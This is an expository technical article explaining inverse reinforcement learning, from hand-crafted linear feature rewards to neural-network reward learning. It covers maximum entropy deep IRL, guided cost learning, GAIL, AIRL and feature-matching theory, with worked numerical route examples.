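# Learning rewards from demonstrations with neural networks instead of hand-crafted features

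## What inverse reinforcement learning does, and what a feature is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from examples of someone doing a task well, so that the reward explains what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward, which is a number for each situation, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Writing the reward is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps mildly prefers the middle lane, and trades these off against one another. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could write a reward for driving well. They add that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until it produces the behaviour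 they want.

One could also copy the driver's actions directly, without learning a reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that copying captures how an expert solves a task, while a reward captures why. Learning the reward should work better in new situations. A rule that maps situations to actions can become useless after a small change in the surroundings, whereas a reward, as Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, often needs only to be extended. How far that holds depends a good deal on what the reward is built from. Early methods built it from a short list of measurements chosen by an engineer. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to compute it with a neural network instead.

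### The task and its inverse

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models how taxi drivers cross a city, using GPS records from Pittsburgh. The *state* is the stretch of road the cab is on. An *action* is what the driver does at the next junction, and the *dynamics* are the rule that determines which state follows. On a road map the dynamics are deterministic, since a given turn always leads to the same road. In other settings they involve chance. In a grid world that Abbeel and Ng used for testing, an attempted move had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one.

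A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and a *trajectory* is the state-by-state record of one trip. The reward assigns a number to each state or action. A driver's reward is more naturally described as a *cost* (time, fuel, stress), which is a reward with its sign reversed. Researchers who state the inverse problem in terms of costs often call it inverse optimal control. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it collects, usually with later rewards shrunk at every step by a discount factor γ.

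The Pittsburgh model has over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, and no cost is added after the destination is reached. If the cost of each segment is known, finding the lowest-cost route is routine. The inverse problem is to infer the costs from observed routes.

The inverse reinforcement learning problem has no unique answer. If every segment costs zero, every route is optimal, including the ones the drivers took. Doubling all the costs also leaves the same routes optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) first characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and then needed a way to pick one. As Arora and Doshi describe it, Ng and Russell's method prefers the reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the widest total margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This preference is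 a tie-breaking rule and not evidence about what the expert wanted.

The ambiguity also makes success hard to measure. Comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number penalises differences that don't affect behaviour. Counting the states where two policies disagree can understate the harm from a single bad decision. Arora and Doshi settle on comparing values, which means running the policy that the learned reward produces, scoring it with the true reward, and measuring how far it falls short of the expert. This is only possible in artificial tests, where the true reward is known.

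### Features and the linear reward

The most direct way to store a reward is a table with one number per state. For Pittsburgh that means 300,000 numbers, and the data give no basis for setting the number for a street that no cab drove down. So researchers describe each state by a few *features*, measurable properties that an engineer picks in advance, and make the reward depend on those. Ziebart and colleagues described each road segment by its type, speed and number of lanes, and by the kind of turn the driver makes, which came to 22 counts in all.

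A *linear reward* is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights. Inverse reinforcement learning then only has to learn w.

Suppose a driver can reach the station by six miles of interstate, one mile of local road and two turns, or by five miles of local road and four turns, and takes the interstate. Let the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ be how much the driver dislikes an interstate mile, a local mile and a turn. The choice makes sense if 6w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ ≤ 5w₂ + 4w₃, which simplifies to 3w₁ ≤ 2w₂ + w₃. The trip yields only this inequality, which many different weights satisfy. For example, it holds for a driver who minds only turns (0, 0, 1) and for one who is indifferent to turns and dislikes local miles twice as much as interstate miles (1, 2, 0). These two drivers may well choose different routes on a trip where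 the interstate route has more turns. Further trips add inequalities and narrow the set of possible weights, though all-zero weights always satisfy them.

A policy's *feature expectations*, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)], are the discounted sum of the features of the states it visits, averaged over chance. They form a list with one entry per feature. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's value is also a weighted sum, w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under any weights, so a learner can do as well as the expert by matching the expert's feature expectations, without knowing the expert's weights.

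Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to those already found, and repeats until the margin falls below a tolerance ε. At that point, if the true reward is linear in the features and its weights are suitably bounded, some mixture of the policies scores within ε of the expert on that reward. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the method may not recover the reward itself.

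Their driving simulator had only 15 features: five for the lane (two of them off the road), and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane, in steps of one car length. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method reproduced each style, as judged by eye. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the polite driver and +0.234 for the "nasty" one, who hit as many cars as possible. It is a pleasant surprise that these weights make sense, because the theory guarantees nothing about individual weights.

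In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted to learn weights on one map that would work on another, for robots crossing outdoor terrain. They treated features as a stack of maps (elevation, slope, vegetation) and looked for weights under which the demonstrated path has a lower cost than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how badly the alternative departs from the demonstration. Each training step runs an ordinary path planner on the current costs, reduced in cells that count as departures, and compares the features along the planner's path with those along the demonstrated path. It then adjusts the weights to lower the cost of the demonstrated path relative to the planner's.

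Ratliff and colleagues took features from a satellite image, using five colour classes and smoothed copies of them. A single example path was enough to train a planner that kept to roads on unseen terrain. A different example produced a planner that kept to the cover of trees. On a second data set, from laser scans, they also trained a classifier to copy the teacher's next move directly. It chose the correct move 70 to 85% of the time but still produced poor paths. Small errors compound over a long route, and a planner that works from costs is partly protected against that.

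Neither method works well when the demonstrator is good but not optimal. Ziebart and colleagues addressed this with a probabilistic model. Many distributions over paths match the drivers' average feature counts, and they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference among paths beyond what the counts require. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, called the *partition function*, is a sum over all trajectories. Routes with equal reward get equal probability, wherever they branch. The training gradient is the difference between the observed feature counts and the model's expected ones, so training adjusts the weights until the two match. This gradient later lets a neural network replace the weighted sum.

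The data covered 25 drivers and about 13,000 trips before filtering. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route with no learning. The model did best, but much of this overlap can be achieved without learning any weights.

### What the engineer puts in

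The choice of features determines which differences between states can affect the reward. Two road segments with identical features get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. The cabs in Pittsburgh drove at all hours, but none of the 22 counts records the time of day. Even with more data, no setting of the weights could represent a driver who avoids a certain kind of road only at rush hour.

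Abbeel and Ng quantify the effect of leaving part of the reward out of the features. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus some remainder, their method can fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the largest value of that remainder. Small omissions therefore do little harm, but an engineer who doesn't know the true reward can't check whether an omission is small.

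An engineer who rules out irrelevant features in advance reduces the number of demonstrations the learner needs. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough, where k is the number of features and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The formula does not include the number of states. In their grid world of 16,384 cells, described by 64 features, the learner came close to the expert's performance with a few trajectories, and it needed even fewer when they told it which features had non-zero weight.

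Arora and Doshi cite a proof that the accuracy of IRL depends closely on how the correct features are scaled. How a feature is encoded also matters. If Abbeel and Ng had entered the simulator's distance feature as one number, a linear reward could only have risen or fallen with distance at a constant rate. They instead split distance into ten yes-or-no features, so a reward that was still linear in its features could take any value at each of the ten steps and didn't have to be linear in distance.

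Features can also make the inferred reward informative about the people giving the demonstrations. Arora and Doshi mention a helicopter controller whose reward weighed 24 features of an expert pilot's flying. In *Learning Strategy in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) inferred a reward from recorded matches. The reward captured enough strategy to distinguish the expert from players of other skill levels and styles.

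### Nonlinear rewards before deep networks

A weighted sum of features cannot express how one feature changes another's effect on the reward. A steep slope may be fine for a robot on rock but dangerous on wet grass, and separate weights for slope and grass cannot represent that difference. An engineer can add a "steep and grassy" feature by hand, but only after recognizing that the combination matters. Abbeel and Ng listed nonlinear rewards and automatic feature construction as open problems, and several groups worked on them over the following decade without deep networks.

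Boosting, which builds a complicated function by adding up many simple ones, was the earliest of these. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) used it in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* to add new features to maximum margin planning, each one the output of a simple classifier or regression, and applied the result to outdoor robots and legged locomotion. According to Arora and Doshi, a related successor called LEARCH compares the planner's current path with the demonstrated one. It marks points where the cost should rise (the planner went there and the teacher did not) and points where it should fall, generalises those corrections across the whole space of feature values, and then plans again.

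In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Levine, Popović and Koltun built logical conjunctions, such as "steep and grassy", from a large collection of simple component features and kept those relevant to the demonstrated policy. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), also used conjunctions but found them by Bayesian inference. Their reward is again a weighted sum, now of the conjunctions. Conjunctions work well for rewards that change in steps but poorly for rewards that depend on a count. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a reward depending on how many of nine neighbouring cells are blue would need 2⁹ conjunctions, one for every colour pattern.

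*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses a Gaussian process to represent the reward without explicit rules. The method infers reward values at a set of reference points in feature space and fills in the rest by similarity, so a state whose features lie close to a reference point gets a reward close to the value there. It also learns how relevant each feature is, which determines how much that feature counts in measuring closeness. It can represent almost any smooth reward. However, according to Wulfmeier and colleagues, computation grows with the number of reference points, and a reward that varies sharply needs many of them.

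All of these methods still take an engineer's features as input. The conjunctions combine component features, the Gaussian process measures distance between feature vectors, and boosting fits its corrections in feature space. If two states have the same base features, they get the same reward, however nonlinear the reward function is. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this dependence for their conjunctions when they say that the reward will carry over to any new environment "on which the component features are well defined".

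### Three changes that often arrive together

Moving from a linear reward to a deep network makes at least three changes at once. The reward becomes nonlinear, its inputs change from engineered features to unprocessed states or sensor readings, and the number of adjustable parameters grows from a handful to thousands or more.

| Reward | Form | Inputs | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | linear, with one yes-or-no feature per state | identity of the state | one per state |
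| Linear reward | linear | engineered features | one per feature (15 in the driving simulator, 22 for the taxis) |
| Boosting, conjunctions, Gaussian process | nonlinear | engineered features | varies with the complexity of the reward |
| Network on features | nonlinear | engineered features | usually many more than there are features |
| Network on raw state | nonlinear | unprocessed state or sensor readings | usually more again, since early layers must build the features |

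The columns need to be separate because expressiveness and nonlinearity are different properties, and neither indicates who chose the inputs. The lookup table in the first row is linear, but it has an enormous number of parameters and can represent any reward over states, as Abbeel and Ng note for the version with one feature per state-action pair. However, it does not generalise at all. A tiny network on three features is nonlinear but has few parameters.

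Wulfmeier and colleagues test the changes almost in order. They observe that linear maximum entropy IRL is the simplest kind of neural network, with one linear output connected to all the inputs and no bias term. Adding two hidden layers while keeping the same features gives a network on features. The two models use the same inputs, but the second has more parameters as well as being nonlinear. The Gaussian process is a useful third model to compare because it is nonlinear on the same features without being a network.

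They then removed the hand-crafted features. In one of their test worlds, an engineered feature gives the distance from a cell to the nearest object of some colour. The raw version records only whether such an object is in the cell, so the network has to work out spatial relationships through filters that look at neighbouring cells. Even this raw input is fairly processed, because the objects have already been identified and placed on a grid, unlike those in a camera image.

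For the raw-input version, Wulfmeier and colleagues also switched to a five-layer network. This version needed more demonstrations, which they attribute to its larger number of parameters. That is plausible, but the inputs and the network size changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the extra data was needed to discover the features and how much to fit a bigger model.

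## How a neural network is trained as the reward

A reward network learns only from what people did, whether its inputs are engineered features or raw grid cells. Ordinary supervised training compares a network's output with a correct answer, but nobody can supply the correct reward for a street or a grid cell. Training therefore needs a model that connects rewards to choices, and most deep methods use the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues.

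### The likelihood and its gradient

Write c_θ(τ) for the cost of a trajectory τ, which is the sum of the costs of its states, and let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the cost function. The model gives the trajectory the probability

p(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−c_θ(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

Z is the partition function. Training looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of their probability and averaging gives the loss to minimise:

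L(θ) = (average cost of the demonstrations) + log Z.

Lowering the cost of the demonstrated trajectories reduces the first term, but lowering the cost of any trajectory increases Z. The loss therefore falls only when the demonstrated trajectories become less costly relative to the alternatives. A cost of zero everywhere is a valid solution if the only requirement is that the demonstrations be optimal, but it does poorly under this loss because it makes every trajectory equally likely.

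The derivative of log Z is minus the model's average of ∂c/∂θ, since each trajectory enters with weight exp(−c)/Z, its own probability. So

∂L/∂θ = (average of ∂c/∂θ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∂c/∂θ over the model's trajectories).

For a linear cost, ∂c/∂w is just the list of features, which gives back the familiar difference in feature counts. For a network it helps to regroup the sum by state. Let μ_D(s) be the average number of times a demonstration visits state s, and E[μ(s)] the number of visits the model expects. Then

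∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂c_θ(s)/∂θ.

The first factor depends on the network only through the costs it currently outputs. Backpropagation, the standard routine for training networks, already computes the second. Wulfmeier and colleagues built their method on this split, using the difference in visits where supervised learning uses the error. The method works with any differentiable architecture.

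### Three routes worked by hand

Suppose drivers can take routes of 4, 3 or 5 km between two towns. The features are a route's total length and its unpaved length, both in kilometres. The initial cost counts only total length, so the weights are (1, 0). The values of exp(−cost) for the three routes are then 0.0183, 0.0498 and 0.0067, which add up to Z = 0.0748.

| Route | Distance, unpaved | Drivers' share | Cost | Model's share | Drivers minus model |
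|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| B | 3, 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.665 | −0.465 |
| C | 5, 0 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.090 | 0.010 |

The drivers cover 3.9 km on average, 0.4 km of it unpaved. Under the model, the expected distances are 3.425 km in total and 1.330 km unpaved. The loss gradient is the drivers' averages minus these expected distances, about (0.475, −0.930). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the weight on unpaved road rises from zero.

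The weight on distance falls at first, then recovers. After one step of size 1, the weights are (0.525, 0.930) and the model's shares are 54%, 14% and 32%. The model now predicts that too many drivers will take the long way round on C, so the next gradient raises the distance weight. With small enough steps, the weights settle near (1.95, 1.60), where the model matches the drivers' shares exactly.

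If each route is treated as a single state, the signals passed back into the network are the numbers in the last column (0.455, −0.465 and 0.010). Training should raise the reward of A, lower the reward of B and leave C nearly unchanged. Multiplying these signals by the routes' features and adding them up gives (0.475, −0.930) again, so the linear model is a special case of this method.

Route C shows why the choice of function matters. Its own signal is almost zero, yet the linear step above cut its cost from 5 to 2.62 because C and A share the distance weight. A table with one cost per route would have left C's cost almost unchanged. A network's effect on C would fall somewhere in between, depending on its architecture and current weights, and is hard to predict.

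Two weights can match all three shares here only because the shares must add up to one. With a hundred routes, the linear cost would match only the average distance and the average unpaved length. Training pushes a flexible enough network to match the share of every route whose features differ from the others', including shares that are due to chance in a small sample.

### The loop of deep maximum entropy IRL

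Wulfmeier and colleagues work with rewards, so their training climbs the log-likelihood and a positive signal raises a state's reward. The inputs are the features of every state, the lists of states and actions, the dynamics, and a count of how often the demonstrators took each action in each state. After setting initial weights, the algorithm repeats seven lines:

1. Run the network forward on every state's features to get a reward for each state.
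2. Solve the task for those rewards, which gives a policy.
3. Follow that policy through the dynamics to get the expected visits E[μ].
4. Compute the log-likelihood, by multiplying the demonstrators' action counts by the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities.
5. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrators' visits, μ_D − E[μ].
6. Send that difference back through the network to get a gradient for each weight.
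7. Update the weights. The full objective also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Line 2 is a softened form of value iteration. It starts every state's value at minus infinity, except the goal's, which it holds at zero. It then sets Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, to the reward plus the expected value of the next state, and sets V(s), the value of state s, to the *soft maximum* of its Q-values, log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). It alternates these two updates until the values change by no more than a tolerance. The policy is then π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

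A soft maximum is slightly larger than the ordinary maximum. For the three routes, with rewards of −4, −3 and −5, the ordinary maximum is −3 and the soft maximum is −2.59, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rewards, 0.0748. The value at the start is log Z, so dynamic programming computes a sum over exponentially many trajectories without listing them.

Line 3 places a probability of one on the start state. At each step, the routine moves each state's probability to neighbouring states according to the policy and the dynamics, and clears any probability that has reached the goal. Summing each state's probability over the steps gives its expected number of visits.

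If the states form a regular grid, a convolutional network can compute the rewards for the whole map in one pass, and one backward pass handles the signals from all the states. Planning takes the most computation, since lines 2 and 3 run again after every change to the weights. These lines also require a complete model of the dynamics and a list of states short enough to sweep repeatedly. Both conditions hold for a grid or a road map, but neither holds for a robot arm that handles objects with unknown physical properties. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) set out to train a cost network for that case.

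### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues estimate Z from samples. The robot draws M trajectories from a distribution q by moving, and the method weights each one to correct for how often q produces it:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j w_j, where w_j = exp(−c_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j).

This is *importance sampling*. The gradient has the same form as before, except that the weighted samples replace the model's trajectories. The backpropagated signal is 1/N for each of the N demonstrations, and minus the sample's weight divided by the total weight for each sample.

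The accuracy of the estimate depends on q. Suppose that in the route example q gives A and C equal probability and B none. The average weight is then about 0.025, a third of the true Z, because B contributes the other two thirds. Earlier sample-based methods fixed q in advance, either spreading it uniformly or keeping it close to the demonstrations. The best choice is q proportional to exp(−c_θ). Every weight then equals Z, so a single sample would be enough. But that distribution depends on the cost, which the method is still learning.

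The cost network and q therefore have to improve together. Guided cost learning initialises q as a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. Each round draws new trajectories from q, adds them to the earlier ones, updates the cost network on all of them, and then improves q against the new cost. Improving q means minimising its expected cost minus its entropy, and the exact minimiser is the ideal q ∝ exp(−c_θ).

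For this step, Finn and colleagues use a reinforcement learning method that fits a separate linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the latest trajectories. They limit how much q can change in one round so that a bad early estimate of the cost doesn't shift it too far. Training produces both a cost and a controller.

Wulfmeier and colleagues solve the whole task between updates of the reward. Guided cost learning instead revises the cost after each step of policy improvement, so it never has to solve the whole task for a cost that is about to change.

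Old samples came from earlier versions of q, so the method computes each sample's weight from its average density under all the controllers that generated the stored samples. Some earlier work dropped the weights, which Finn and colleagues show gives an inconsistent estimate of the likelihood.

The sampler that never draws B causes another problem. A fifth of the drivers take B, so lowering its cost lowers the first term of the loss. Normally log Z would rise to compensate, but if no sample contains B, the estimated Z doesn't change, and training can push the cost of B towards minus infinity while the loss keeps falling. This can happen even with the linear cost, through the unpaved weight.

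Finn and colleagues report that the objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice" when the batches are small. They fix this by adding the demonstrations in each batch to the samples used for estimating Z, so that lowering the cost of a demonstrated trajectory always raises the estimate. This requires a density for the demonstrations, which is unknown, so they approximate it with a single Gaussian fitted to them.

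### Putting structure back with regularisers

Hand-crafted features limit what a cost can be. A network on raw state has no such limit, and penalising large weights doesn't help much, because different weights can affect the cost very differently. Finn and colleagues add two penalties on the cost's behaviour over time instead. One applies to demonstrations and samples alike and discourages abrupt changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory:

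g_lcr(τ) = Σ_t [(c_θ(x_{t+1}) − c_θ(x_t)) − (c_θ(x_t) − c_θ(x_{t−1}))]².

The abbreviation "lcr" stands for "locally constant rate". Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 along a trajectory incur no penalty because they fall by 2 at every step. Costs of 10, 9, 3 and 2 incur a penalty of 50 because the slope goes from −1 to −6 and back. The penalty suppresses the rapid variation typical of overfitting and makes the cost easier to optimise again later.

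The other penalty applies only to demonstrations of tasks with a definite end, such as putting a plate in a rack:

g_mono(τ) = Σ_t [max(0, c_θ(x_t) − c_θ(x_{t−1}) − 1)]².

Its purpose, according to Finn and colleagues, is to make the cost fall strictly as the demonstration proceeds, assuming that someone reaching for a goal keeps getting closer to it in some sense. But the printed formula doesn't penalize rises of up to one unit per step, and a strict fall would require a plus sign before the 1. With either sign, the formula discourages costs that jump up in the middle of a good demonstration.

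The network computes a list of learned features y, and its last layer sets the cost to ‖Ay + b‖² plus a fixed penalty on motor torque, so the part of the cost that depends on the state can't go below zero. The networks in the simulated tasks had roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters.

The engineer no longer specifies which measurements matter, but still assumes that the task progresses steadily. That assumption is reasonable for pouring or inserting, but would make little sense for keeping to a lane, where the situation after a minute of good driving is no better than at the start. It is a weaker kind of knowledge than a list of features, and easier to supply.

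### Guided cost learning as an adversarial network

In guided cost learning, each cost update raises the cost of sampled trajectories relative to the demonstrations, and the sampler then moves toward trajectories whose current cost is low. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were invented for producing images, have the same structure. A *generator* produces samples, a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a given sample is real, and each trains against the other.

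If real trajectories have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator is D(τ) = p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)). In the route example, with a generator that follows the initial model, D is 0.74 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.53 for C. The value for B is low because most of the trips along B come from the generator.

The resemblance is exact, as Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed. A normal discriminator outputs D directly. Theirs takes the generator's density q as given and learns only the cost:

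D_θ(τ) = (exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

Here Z is a trainable number, and the value that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. At that value, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to θ is the maximum entropy gradient.

The generator's loss is the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own samples. Substituting the formula for D turns this expression into log q + c_θ + log Z, so the loss equals expected cost minus entropy, plus a constant. Guided cost learning minimises the same objective when it improves its sampler.

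The proof relies on using the current model in place of the unknown density of the demonstrations, treating the importance weights as constants when differentiating, and summing two common variants of the generator loss. None of these choices seems unreasonable, but a standard GAN is not automatically a method for learning costs.

This special discriminator is optimal when exp(−c_θ)/Z equals p, regardless of the generator, so the optimal cost doesn't depend on the sampler used to find it. In the route example, B's cost is then 1.25 higher than A's and C's is 1.95 higher, the same differences as under the weights (1.95, 1.60).

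### GAIL, and why its discriminator is not a reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) arrived at adversarial training by questioning why one should learn a cost if the aim is to act like the expert. They noted that a cost doesn't tell the learner what to do, and that learning one usually requires reinforcement learning in an inner loop. Their method, GAIL, learns the policy directly.

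Their analysis also shows precisely what a more expressive cost requires of the learner. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Ho and Ermon prove that learning a cost by maximum entropy IRL and then training a policy on it produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where the measure of closeness depends only on how the cost is regularised.

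Restricting the cost to a bounded weighted sum of features leads to matching the expert's feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Without any restriction, the policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly, in every state and for every action. This is a bad target when the set of demonstrations is finite, because most state-action pairs never appear in the data and the policy would have to avoid them all just because nobody demonstrated them.

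Ho and Ermon therefore choose a regulariser that allows any negative cost function but adapts its penalty to the expert's data. It turns closeness into a classification problem: how well can the best discriminator tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's? Their algorithm has three steps per round:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Take a gradient step on a discriminator network that separates the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's.
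3. Take one step of policy improvement, using the discriminator's output as the cost and limiting how far the policy can move.

The cost in step 3 is the logarithm of the probability that a pair came from the learner. Ho and Ermon use D for this probability, the reverse of the convention above. When the policy chooses the three routes in its starting shares, the best discriminator gives costs of −1.35 for A, −0.26 for B and −0.75 for C. These costs correctly push the policy to use A more and B less.

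But these costs measure the gap between the drivers and the current policy. Once the policy reproduces the drivers' 70, 20 and 10%, no classifier can tell the two apart, so every route has a probability of one half and a cost of −0.69. A new policy trained on that cost would not learn to prefer A to C. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule out GAIL's discriminator as a reward for this reason.

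By then, the policy contains the drivers' preferences. Finn, Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the discriminator, because GAIL's has no separate term for the generator's density, so the cost remains implicit and can't be extracted. In practice, training stops before the discriminator is completely flat, but the remaining pattern depends on the policy at that moment. GAIL needs no hand-crafted features, and it learns something that looks like a reward during training but can't be reused elsewhere.

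### AIRL

Fu and colleagues developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to recover a reward while keeping GAIL's efficiency. They began with the special discriminator that Finn, Christiano and colleagues had described only in theory. A direct implementation learned very poorly because this discriminator evaluates whole trajectories, which makes the estimates vary too much from sample to sample.

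Judging one action at a time fixes the variance. The discriminator becomes

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

where f is the network and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability for the action. As before, the discriminator can reach one half everywhere without f becoming flat, because π absorbs the difference. At the optimum, though, f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. That is the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better it is than the expert's average from that state. The advantage already contains the consequences of acting in that particular environment, so it mostly tells a new learner to copy the expert. If a wall moves, it still recommends the old way round.

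To separate the goal from the consequences, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The terms with h form a *reward shaping* term. Along a trajectory they cancel except for the value at the start, so they change the reward of each step without changing which behaviour is best. Any effect of this kind that the data contain can go into h, and g is what one keeps as the reward. Fu and colleagues recommend letting g see only the state and not the action, and they prove that g then recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state.

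As in GAIL, training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. The current policy generates transitions, and logistic regression trains the discriminator to distinguish them from the expert's. The policy is then trained on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s) after substituting the formula for D. The policy therefore maximises the learned reward plus its own entropy, which is the maximum entropy objective.

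### Methods without the inner loop or the game

Adversarial training avoids solving the task from scratch at every update, but it requires training two networks against each other. Several groups have since tried to simplify this. *Single-loop* methods do one round of policy improvement per reward update, much as guided cost learning does, but without a discriminator. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) adds a reward update that guarantees that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls between rounds. The guarantee assumes that the policy can be computed exactly, which is seldom possible in the large problems that call for a network.

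*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that updates both the cost network and the policy after each new state-action pair from the expert. The method stores no trajectories, which suits a machine that has to learn during the demonstration.

A single learned function can also represent both the reward and the policy. IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021) trains the soft Q-function directly on the demonstrations. The policy is then proportional to exp(Q), and a reward can be recovered from Q. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) argues that this reward is not very accurate because Q is not strictly constrained to satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to its reward and the value of the states that follow. Another single-loop method, f-IRL, learns an explicit reward, but that reward depends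 only on the state, and the single-loop version of f-IRL has no proof of convergence.

Training from a fixed set of recordings doesn't by itself remove the adversarial game between the policy and the reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) presents an offline method for uses such as modelling animal behaviour, where nobody can run a new policy in the original setting. The method infers a distribution of rewards for each state and action, but it still trains the policy to maximise an objective that the reward is trained to minimise.

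*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) simplifies training the most, by working in stages without returning to earlier ones. It first uses a diffusion model, a network that generates actions by removing noise step by step, to find how an action's likelihood changes when the action is varied slightly. It then uses this information to recover the soft values, and uses those values to recover the rewards.

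*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does something similar with more ordinary tools. It starts from a reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, the logarithm of the expert's policy. This is the same unhelpful reward that the simpler form of AIRL finds, but it takes little work to get by fitting a classifier to predict the expert's action and taking the logarithm of the predicted probabilities. All other rewards that explain the same behaviour differ from it by a shaping term, so the remaining task is to choose one of them.

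The user makes that choice by stating a *normalisation*, for instance that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. More generally, the user names a reference policy μ and its average reward g(s) in each state. The method then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ · (expected Q at the next state, with the action drawn from μ)

by repeated regression, and the reward is Q(s, a) minus its average under μ, plus g(s). The equation contains no maximum, because μ is fixed, so nothing in it requires planning or policy optimisation.

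The three routes involve a single decision, so the recursion is trivial. The logarithms of the drivers' shares are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303. Adding 0.357 to each sets the reward of A to zero and gives 0, −1.25 and −1.95, the same differences as before, without using a loop.

The method replaces some difficulties with others. The classifier has to estimate the probability of actions that the expert rarely takes, and the logarithm of a small probability is very sensitive to error, so a nearly deterministic expert is the hardest kind to learn from. Errors in the policy estimate carry over into the reward, and their effect grows the further ahead the expert looks. Using the method doesn't always avoid adversarial training either. In the paper's main comparison with an earlier staged method, both methods start from a policy that AIRL estimated. The normalisation also has to come from outside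 the data. If doing nothing penalises the expert in some states but not in others, the method will return a precise but wrong reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly.

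## Theory: what demonstrations can settle with and without features

Users have to supply a normalisation because demonstrations alone seldom determine a reward. How much ambiguity remains depends on which rewards the learner considers. Abbeel and Ng proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, a learner can perform about as well as the expert without identifying the reward. Most later theoretical work drops the feature list and establishes what other information is needed instead.

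### The feature-matching guarantee

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is w* · φ(s), with k known features that each lie between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then

|value of the expert − value of π| = |w* · (μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε.

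The equality holds because value is linear in the feature expectations. The next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last holds because the length of w* is at most 1. The bound applies to every reward of this form.

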